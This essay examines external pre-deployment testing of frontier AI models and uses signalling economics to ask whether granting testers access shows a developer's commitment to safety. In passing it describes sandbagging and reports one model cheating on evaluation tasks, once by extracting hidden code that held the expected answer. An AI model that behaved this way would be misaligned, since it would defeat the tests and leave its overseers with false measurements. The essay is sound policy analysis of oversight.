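# Pre-deployment access for external testers as a costly commitment by AI developers

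## Who tests frontier models before release, and on what terms

Pre-deployment access is permission to test an AI model before its public release. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, grant it to external testers, who look for abilities or behaviour that could do serious harm, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or a tendency to deceive the people in charge of the model. Some external testers are government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The rest are independent evaluators outside government, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Legal duties to test are few and recent, and for most of the practice's short history developers were free to refuse external testers access.

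### One test from start to finish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with independent evaluators and includes excerpts from the contracts they sign. It is a developer's account of its own conduct, and other developers may do things differently. The contract excerpts are firmer evidence than the description around them, and they show the terms a tester accepts before getting any access.

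The tester first signs a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, the outputs of any unreleased model, the tester's own findings, and anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products and research. The tester may still publish for noncommercial research or education, but OpenAI must review and approve the text first, and the text must not disclose confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing. According to one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and the tester may make disclosures that a law or a court requires.

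OpenAI then gives testers the model, often as a checkpoint, a version saved during training that may differ from the product customers later use. By default, testers get a version meant for the public. Because that version refuses dangerous requests, a biologist may learn little from it about what the model knows. For certain tests, OpenAI therefore provides a safeguards-off version, with refusals or filters reduced or removed. Those who tested GPT-5 for hacking and biological risks in 2025 ran it both with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can reveal sandbagging, where a model detects a test and underperforms on purpose. OpenAI says it also shared selected results from its own evaluations and, where necessary, kept no record of what testers typed.

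The outside teams choose their own methods. For GPT-5, they examined how long the model could work unaided, whether it would scheme against or deceive its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems. METR measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covered practical knowledge of working with viruses. Separately, OpenAI asked a panel of subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves.

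When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, it trained copies of the model towards harmful abilities in biology and hacking to learn how dangerous it could become in hostile hands. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the large developers had the equipment to do this, so it gave outside assessors its methods and results to criticise over several weeks. This review took fewer resources than outside testing would have, but it made the assessors more dependent on OpenAI, since they could find faults in its experiment without being able to run a different one.

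After testing, the tester reports to the developer. The contract makes this report confidential from the start, and the published excerpts include no requirements for what OpenAI must do with it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI changed its experiments after the assessors commented, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is the most complete response to outside criticism that the company describes, but it concerned how to measure the risk. Deciding whether a finding should delay a launch is harder, and the developer still makes that decision.

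The public usually sees a summary in the system card, the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests, which normally appears at release. A tester may also publish a longer report once OpenAI has approved it, as METR did for GPT-5 and Apollo Research did for an earlier model, o1. The contract's definition of an unreleased model includes individual versions and snapshots, so results from an early checkpoint can remain confidential after the launch of the product developed from it, and a tester still needs OpenAI's permission to publish them.

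### The testers and who pays them

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Department of Commerce, and focuses on national security risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and military misuse. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards off, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and specialists from other agencies may join the tests. Its agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which private evaluators can rarely offer. Developers also work with its British counterpart, AISI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft, for instance, had signed similar agreements with both.

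Independent evaluators tend to specialise. METR studies what models can do without a person steering them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk and Irregular on hacking.

External testers do not reach all developers equally. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, done without company involvement, cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Nor does the partnership label show whether testing took place before release. METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after OpenAI launched the model.

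Taxpayers fund the government institutes. OpenAI offers compensation to all independent evaluators, as direct payment, credit for using its models, or both. It says that some decline and that payment never depends on the result. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model) from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

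A rule that pay cannot depend on results removes the most direct way to buy a favorable report, but the developer still decides whom to invite next time. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* noted in autumn 2026 that large AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them at all. An evaluator that relies on contracts for income has a reason to stay on good terms with its clients, and even one that refuses payment, as METR does, needs developers to grant it access.

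### From GPT-4 to the agreements of May 2026

External testing before release is newer than most of the companies involved. OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of early checkpoints to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first entry on METR's list, covering GPT-4 and Claude, is from the same month. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, several governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release, but this was a political pledge with no penalty for ignoring it.

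The US AI Safety Institute, founded under President Biden, announced written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 on testing models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted that the body kept its main task of evaluating models under voluntary agreements. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated the two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

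On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The timing was partly due to Anthropic's announcement the month before of Mythos, a model it said was far better at hacking than other models. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, and banks, utilities and governments became alarmed. The agreements also carried out a July 2025 promise to check commercial models for national security risks.

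According to the announcement, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST includes assessments of released models in that total and does not say how many evaluations took place before release or how they divide among developers. The figure therefore shows that the programme is active, but not that any one company submits its models regularly.

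The companies had their own reasons to sign. Microsoft tests its models itself, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told CNN in a statement that CAISI offers additional "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). If government testing teaches a company about its own product, it is a service to the company as well as an inspection. Google declined to comment on its agreement, and xAI did not reply.

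### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget by AP's comparison, although most of the leading developers are American. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the companies it examines. She thought the May agreements might help by bringing in more resources, but CAISI would then depend partly on the companies it tests.

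CAISI has not kept a director for long. Elizabeth Kelly, the first, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House had Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, removed after only days in the post. Officials had just realised that he used to work at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, though *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described his appointment as an interim one from the outset. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since been the centre's acting director.

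The White House has also become more involved in CAISI's work. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and take down the May announcement of the three agreements, according to sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In the autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most documents on its work use the older name. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could bias findings in the industry's favour, while others think it might bring the centre more attention and money.

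OpenAI has been one of CAISI's defenders. It talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's powers and asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. A company that saw government testing purely as a burden would have little reason to do this, which suggests that giving access is not simply a sacrifice for developers.

### The National Security Agency and the voluntary programme

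The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, gained influence as CAISI's declined. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, the White House told several agencies to build a classified method for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other officials, which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the first users, whom the developer and government choose together. The public launch may come later still.

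Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed its framework for testing AI models by its deadline at the beginning of August, and that the framework is voluntary and covers only hacking. It does not include tests for biological risk or scheming, which independent evaluators run. The administration also told developers that the framework would exclude models with publicly available weights.

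Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency was in talks with developers to gain "access to all the models". Access might mean using a company's own service, running a model on government computers, or trying it against classified networks. According to Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba*, he did not confirm that any developer had given the agency access to an unreleased model, or say clearly whether the programme was fully running. He also spoke of acquiring the newest AI for the NSA's own work, so a developer that gives the agency's testers access is also showing its product to a possible customer.

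By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had chosen to disclose that the company submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". The framework remained confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor a company has to publish results or say who took part. A developer can therefore join or stay away without the public knowing.

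The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the standards, and it concedes that an extra assessor would add time and cost. The proposal would make the test more credible, but participation would still be voluntary.

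### What the agreements oblige a developer to do

On the public evidence, the CAISI agreements commit developers to very little. According to NIST's announcement, they "enable" evaluation before release, and developers "frequently" provide versions with safeguards off. The announcement mentions no duty to submit every model, wait for the results or change a launch because of them, and it refers to "voluntary product improvements". It is only a summary, though, and the agreements themselves may bind the companies more tightly.

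The contract excerpts from OpenAI are more specific and place nearly all the duties on the tester, who must keep information confidential, protect the material and seek approval before publishing. They set no deadline for OpenAI to supply a model and no minimum testing time. These are also selected passages, and OpenAI describes them as illustrative.

The executive order is plainer than either, stating that its testing provisions do not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release. Similarly, a two-page accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess each company's safety controls but creates no new regulatory requirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

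Because so little compels developers to give outside testers early access to their models, those that do presumably think it worthwhile. Some may risk a lot, including a delayed launch, a leaked secret, an embarrassing finding, or a document that turns up in a lawsuit. Others may risk almost nothing and gain free expertise and official goodwill. Outsiders see the same announcement in either case, so they can't tell from it what a developer gives up by letting testers in, or what its willingness shows about how much it would sacrifice for safety voluntarily.

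## When a cost makes a promise believable

Any developer can say it would put safety ahead of speed, even one that wouldn't. The standard account of how honest parties can set themselves apart from imitators comes from a paper about hiring.

### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones when hiring. In his example, a poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker 2. Either can buy education, which in this model teaches nothing useful. A quantity *y* of education costs a poor worker *y* in money, time and effort, but a good worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

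A poor worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than the 1 he gets without education whenever *y*\* is above 1. A good worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 as long as *y*\* is below 2. So if the requirement is between 1 and 2, good workers get the education and poor workers don't. The employer's belief that educated workers are better is then correct, even though the education didn't make anyone a better worker.

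Economists call this a separating outcome because the two kinds of people act differently, so observers can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, both kinds act alike and observers learn nothing from the act. Spence's market can also produce a pooling outcome. Suppose half the workers are poor, and the employer pays 1 to the uneducated and 1.5, the average worth of a worker, to anyone with 0.4 units of education. A poor worker then nets 1.1 from buying the education and a good one 1.3, so both buy it. The employer learns nothing from the certificate, yet any applicant without one would be worse off. Access for external testers could become a pooling outcome too if every large developer grants it because refusing would look bad.

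The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains that signalling works only if the cost differs enough among the senders. A test that cost every developer $100 million would mainly identify the rich developers rather than the committed ones. An equal cost can still separate committed developers from the others if the committed ones place a higher value on what they get in return, but there is no obvious reason why they should value official goodwill or a government contract more than their rivals do.

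Making the act more expensive does not always help either. Raising Spence's education requirement from 1.1 units to 1.9 sorts workers no better and wastes more of the productive workers' resources. Even when the act costs more productive workers less, it may not separate them from the others if the available options are too far apart. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would not reliably keep less productive workers out, and three would cost more productive workers more than they gained. Developers would face a similar gap if they could offer testers only a quick look at the public product or an open-ended inspection.

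The reward matters as much as the cost. Spence noted that if education made workers productive enough relative to its cost, everyone would buy a lot of it and it might stop working as a signal. Developers also gain from external testing, so what matters is the net cost of access, which is what a developer loses by admitting testers minus what it gains. Even a developer with no interest in safety would pay $30 million for a test that brings in $40 million worth of help.

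In Spence's model, the employer eventually finds out how good each worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about education. Outsiders seldom find out how committed an AI developer is to safety, because this becomes clear only when safety visibly conflicts with revenue, so a wrong belief about what granting access shows could last for years. But Spence limited his model to applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas the leading AI developers are few and release models often. A developer that breaks a promise may be trusted less at its next launch, which gives its word some weight even when the promise was easy to make.

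### Quek's four kinds of cost

Political scientists borrowed the idea to explain how states make threats believable, and for a long time they recognised two kinds of costly signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Kai Quek, 2020) argues that there are four, distinguished by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

| | Sender pays whether or not it keeps its word | Bill depends on whether it keeps its word |
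|---|---|---|
| **Paid up front** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost | Tied-hands cost |

If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction money is a sunk cost. Running the base is an instalment cost, which for Quek includes the continuing risk of an accident as well as the wages. A leader who makes a public threat ties his hands, because he loses reputation only if he backs down. A reducible cost is an outlay that the sender can offset by following through. Quek's example is someone who packs before threatening to move out. Packing takes effort, but it makes leaving easier. Most real signals combine several of these kinds of cost.

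Quek then tested how people respond to each kind, in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description gave one kind of cost and set it at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

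| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than no cost at all. The difference for high instalment costs could be due to chance, perhaps because people discount costs the sender has not yet incurred. Low costs of these three kinds did not make the threat more believable. They scored slightly below a threat with no cost, though that difference could also be due to chance. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a bigger one. Only reducible costs added credibility at each step up in cost.

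If this carried over to AI, a token amount of access would persuade few people unless the developer could recover what it spent by acting on the results. But the experiments differ from the AI case. Participants knew the exact cost, which outsiders almost never do when a developer admits testers. Ratings for a threat that cost X nothing also ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the experiments, so the wording of the scenario seems to have mattered more than a high cost did in three of the four. Comparing figures within a row is therefore safer than comparing them between rows.

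The ratings also measure whether people believe a signal, not whether they are right to believe it. In earlier experiments that Quek recounts, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were no more likely to back down when they did. So an audience can ignore an informative signal, and presumably it can also believe an uninformative one.

### Sorting the costs of access

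*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by the Georgetown centre CSET, applied the four kinds of cost to AI. It classed public commitments to test models as tied hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and lasting arrangements to verify what AI systems do as instalment costs. Spending on models whose workings people can interpret was classed as a reducible cost, because the developer can recoup it later.

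In a case study on private companies and the release of language models, CSET noted that Anthropic had held back Claude until another company released a comparable product. CSET counted the delay as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's safety promises more credible. Spence's condition is harder to satisfy. A company whose product was not ready would also have waited, and would have given up less. To read the delay as evidence of commitment, an observer has to know that Claude was ready to sell and that a less committed company would have lost more by waiting.

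CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well, but the sender bears a sunk cost whether or not it backs down. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements among the sunk costs. A government might show its seriousness by imposing them, but a developer shows very little about itself by obeying a rule that binds all its competitors too.

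The same scheme can sort the costs of pre-deployment access once it is clear what promise the access should support. Here, the developer is promising to fix or hold back a dangerous model even when doing so costs it money.

| Cost of access | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time and secure facilities | Sunk, partly reducible | The developer spends the money before testing starts, and recovers some of it if it uses the results to improve the model |
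| Days lost before release | Instalment, then sunk | A developer that agrees to future tests accepts future delays; once a launch has slipped, the time is gone |
| Risk of leaked secrets | Instalment | The risk lasts as long as testers know something valuable, however well the developer behaves |
| Unflattering findings | Tied-hands, if the tester can publish | A developer that launches with a known fault suffers more than one that fixes it |
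| Legal exposure | Tied-hands | A record of a danger is worst for a developer that knew about it and went ahead |

The tied-hands costs are the most direct evidence of commitment because they fall hardest on a developer that breaks the promise. They are also easy to weaken, since a contractual right to redact a tester's report can remove most of the cost of an unflattering finding.

Release delays and leaks hurt a developer whether or not it keeps its promise. They can therefore distinguish committed developers from others only if they hurt less committed developers more for some other reason, such as a careless developer's models taking longer to fix. Spending on testing facilities is a weaker signal of commitment than it looks, because a developer that cares only about selling a reliable product would also recover part of the money.

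### What a test reveals, and what silence reveals

In Spence's model, education provides information only through who chooses to get it. Testing an AI model also produces facts about that model, which can be useful even if every developer submits to testing and nobody learns anything about commitment. A separate branch of economics studies what people should conclude when someone keeps such facts private.

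Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* developed the basic argument in 1981. Imagine five developers whose models have safety scores from 1 to 5. Each can publish its score for free but cannot falsify it. If all five stay silent, the public assumes an average score of 3, so the developers with a 4 or a 5 publish. The public now knows that the silent ones average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 also publishes. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and the public can infer its score. If this argument is right, no law has to force disclosure, because a sceptical public treats silence as a sign of a low score.

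The chain breaks when publishing is expensive, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Robert Verrecchia in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Verrecchia considered companies whose disclosures would help their competitors, and AI developers are in a similar position.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that test results, once public, are worth anything from $0 to $100 million to a developer, with every value equally likely, and that publishing costs *c*. Developers with results worth less than some threshold *t* stay silent, and the public values each silent developer's results at the average for that group, *t*/2. A developer at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. If publishing costs $10 million, developers with results worth less than $20 million stay silent.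 At $30 million the threshold is $60 million, and at $50 million or more nobody publishes. As publishing becomes more expensive, more developers with decent results stay silent along with those whose results are bad, so the public can conclude less from silence.

The argument also works only if the public knows there is something to disclose. Companies can keep quiet about joining the White House's voluntary framework, so outsiders often can't tell a developer that is withholding a bad result from one that never joined.

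Even a published test result is only indirect evidence about a model's developer. A weak model may show no dangerous abilities in any test, even if its developer would have released it regardless of the results. A committed developer may get an alarming result because its model is among the most capable. If it then postpones the launch, the delay is evidence of its commitment, even though the result is bad news about the model. Treating a clean report as proof of commitment would reward companies for building less capable models or choosing easier tests.

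### Two invented developers

An example with made-up numbers puts these parts together. Say that access costs a developer $2 million for each day of delay, plus the chance of a damaging finding multiplied by the $50 million that such a finding would cost:

Cost = days of delay × $2m + chance of a damaging finding × $50m

Suppose Developer A is committed and has already looked hard for problems, so testing delays it by 2 days and has a 10% chance of turning up something damaging. Developer B is less committed and has left more problems to find. Testing delays it by 10 days, assuming it must make repairs before launching, and has a 40% chance of turning up something damaging. Each developer grants access if the benefit in advice, goodwill and reputation outweighs the delay and the risk of a damaging finding.

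| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $4m | $20m |
| Expected cost of a damaging finding | $5m | $20m |
| Total cost | $9m | $40m |
| Net cost if the benefit is $25m | −$16m (a gain) | $15m |
| Net cost if the benefit is $50m | −$41m (a gain) | −$10m (a gain) |

With a benefit of $25 million, A admits testers and B refuses, so an observer who sees only their decisions can tell which is which. The same is true for any benefit between $9 million and $40 million. At $50 million, both admit testers, so the observer can't tell them apart, an outcome called pooling.

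A government that wants to learn which developers are committed could therefore reward access too generously. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how insurers, who cannot see which customers are high risks, offer a choice of policies. Low-risk customers accept a deductible in return for a lower premium, and high-risk customers pay more for full cover, so customers sort themselves by risk. A government might sort developers similarly by offering officials' praise for light testing and something more valuable for testing that leaves testers free to publish, provided the larger reward was not enough to make B accept those terms too.

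The result for a $50 million benefit depends on what the benefit is. If it is expert advice or a government contract, B gets it regardless of what anyone thinks of B, so every B-type developer grants access and pooling is complete. But a reputation for commitment loses value as less committed developers share it. Suppose that the whole $50 million is reputation, that half of all developers are like B, and that the reward shrinks in proportion to the chance that a developer granting access is committed. B breaks even when that chance is 80%, because the reward is then $40 million, which equals B's cost. The chance is 80% when one in four B-type developers grants access. Access would then still be evidence of commitment, but one in five developers granting it would be B-type.

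Contract terms can remove the cost difference between A and B. If both can block publication of a damaging finding, and testing adds just one day for each, then each pays $2 million. Both will allow testing if the benefit is greater than that, and neither will if it is smaller. The announcement that testing took place would look the same as before, but it would have no value as a signal of commitment.

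### Whether the committed developer really pays less

The example depends on A having the lower cost, which it may not, because the formula leaves out leaks. If A leads the field, it may have the most valuable methods to lose. Suppose the expected loss from leaks is $60 million for A and nothing for B, whose methods are already common knowledge. A's total cost rises to $69 million, while B's stays at $40 million. With a benefit of $45 million, B admits testers and A refuses, so anyone who takes access as a sign of commitment picks the wrong company.

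A might admit external testers anyway, since a committed developer is by definition willing to give up some money for safety. But its commitment might also lead it to refuse, if it fears that its methods would reach a more careless competitor. A may also lose more revenue from a delay if its product earns more per day, and it may invite more thorough tests than B, which are more likely to find something damaging. Developers' actual delays are better evidence on this than hypothetical ones.

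Yoder (2026) makes a closely parallel argument about international relations in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. He distinguishes threats, in which a state tries to show it is willing to fight, from reassurance, in which it tries to show its aims are compatible with another state's. He argues that a signal's credibility depends on its net cost to a dishonest sender, and that an honest sender need not pay anything. In the original example, A's $9 million therefore adds nothing to A's credibility, which comes entirely from what B would have to pay.

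A developer that gives testers access is offering reassurance, whereas Quek's participants were judging a threat. Yoder thinks reassurance is harder to make believable than a threat, partly because cooperative gestures tend to leave even well-meaning states more exposed. Their reluctance to make such gestures makes it easier for hostile states to pass for friendly ones. AI developers have a similar reason to be reluctant, because giving testers access could expose their secrets. Motives are also harder to read in reassurance than in threats. A company that opens its model to the government may care about safety, or it may want the government as a customer.

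One difficulty remains in Yoder's account, which is that a state may cooperate only while it is weak. Similarly, a company that needs official goodwill today may need it less after a few successful launches. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises a similar problem for a United States trying to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The potential gains could become so large that an aggressive government would willingly make the sacrifices needed to appear restrained, then break its word afterwards. Intentions can also change when new people take charge or when power changes the people already there.

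Both problems apply to companies. A developer's founders may mean what they say but later lose control to investors who don't share their priorities. And the $40 million deters B from admitting testers only while B has no larger reason to look committed. If a good safety record now would help B avoid strict regulation later, and launching a future model a month early were worth $1 billion, B could afford to admit testers for several releases and then shut them out of that model.

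## Time lost before release

For the hypothetical developers A and B, delay accounted for about half the cost of access. Real developers rarely publish how many days external testing added to a launch, so outsiders have to infer it from system cards, testers' reports and press accounts. Most of these sources give how long a tester had the model, but even a month of access doesn't necessarily delay a release.

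### How testing can hold up a launch

The developer has to prepare access before a test can start. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards off, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the software the model runs in, and updated answers to a questionnaire on risk (METR, 2026). Preparing all this takes staff time, probably from people who are also busy with the launch.

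The testers also need a model close enough to the finished product. If they start early, they test a checkpoint that will still change, but waiting for the final model leaves them less time. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that a former technical employee had called testing on checkpoints bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, starting early makes the results only slightly less accurate and may save weeks.

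Testing takes longer as models improve, because testers need harder tasks to find a model's limits. They also have to check how the model got its answers. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours) if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Another week with the same tasks might not have helped much, since 270 hours is far beyond what those tasks can reliably measure.

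If testers find a fault, the developer has to fix it and someone has to test again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes this cycle for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's staff reproduce the jailbreak, block it and retest. Fixing and retesting are the hardest part to schedule, because nobody knows beforehand what the testers will find.

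None of these steps delays a launch if the developer is still busy with its own work. The delay can be written as:

Days added = day testing and repairs end − day the developer would otherwise have been ready (or zero, if testing ends first)

Suppose a developer has a near-final model and needs 20 more days for its own work before launch. External testers start on day 3 and take 14 days, so they finish on day 17 and do not delay the launch. If they find a fault that takes a week to fix and retest, the work ends on day 24 and the launch slips by 4 days. If the same testers had received the model on day 10, the launch would have slipped by 11 days, even though the developer had been no more careful.

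External testers can work during the time developers already spend testing a model before release. OpenAI evaluated its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, throughout training, then ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it might launch. Before previewing GPT-5.6, it spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening the safeguards, according to *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026). Some customers also had early access. Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath AI, said he had been testing the model "for months", according to *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (Axios, 2026). He was praising the model on social media and may have had earlier versions, but if businesses can try a model months before release, external testers could presumably start then too.

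Testers can also write up their work after the launch, because a developer deciding whether to launch needs their initial findings much more than it needs a finished technical report. The American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together and gave the company their initial findings before release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### How long testers have had

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked developers for the longest continuous period of access they had given any external evaluator before releasing a particular model. Press reports give other figures, mostly from unnamed sources. The best known is a Financial Times story from April 2025. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) relays its details.

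| Model | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Unnamed testers | Six months | TechBriefly, from the Financial Times |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 (April 2025) | Some unnamed testers | Less than a week | TechBriefly, from the Financial Times |
| o3 (April 2025) | Whoever had it longest | More than two weeks | OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute |
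| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks | METR |
| Zhipu AI's model in the 2025 survey | Undisclosed | More than three weeks | Zhipu's answer to the Future of Life Institute |
| xAI's model in the 2025 survey | None commissioned | None | xAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (preview in June 2026) | METR | Length not given | METR |

The two figures for o3 don't contradict each other, because the survey figure is for the longest access and the newspaper's sources described what some testers got. Zhipu's three weeks may be planned access rather than access testers had already been given. The Chinese company ticked the box for having commissioned external tests, but wrote that it "intend[s] to share" the model with organisations it preferred not to name.

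The most recent cases give the least information about testing time. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes what access METR had but not for how long. METR also lists a partnership evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, but gives no testing period. These entries therefore don't show whether METR had more time with either model than it had with GPT-5.

METR said it tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Testers who run out of time are more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

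Staffing also limits testers, as does the launch date, and more weeks of access help only if the tester has people to use them. When METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, it spent roughly one working day trying to get the best performance out of each, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

Eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some at outside testing groups, told the Financial Times that they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take months. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated the claim, and TechBriefly linked the change to competition, particularly from DeepSeek. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, responded that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. When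 Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks.

Automation is a reasonable answer to short testing periods when the tests have fixed questions, which a computer can run overnight, but it is less convincing for an open-ended search. According to the Financial Times, testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. With less than a week, they would have found them after the launch. But GPT-4's testers were inventing methods that later testers could reuse, so six months in 2023 may be a poor standard for 2025. METR's access grew during 2025, from one week for GPT-4.5 to four for GPT-5. The evidence supports the claim that some testers of o3 were rushed, but it does not show that testing periods have kept shrinking.

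### What a week costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median model to reach the top of its capabilities index stayed there for about seven weeks. If rivals keep to their launch dates, a one-week delay shortens that time by about a seventh.

This does not amount to a seventh of the model's revenue, because the developer keeps selling its older models during the delay and the new model keeps earning after another overtakes it. Many models never lead. OpenAI's general-release announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), put GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a different index and advertised it as costing about half as much to run. A customer who cares about price may prefer the model in second place. Seven weeks is also a median, so half of the leaders lasted longer than that.

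A better estimate would count only what the delay changes:

Cost of a week = extra revenue the new model would have earned that week + later revenue from customers who leave because of the wait

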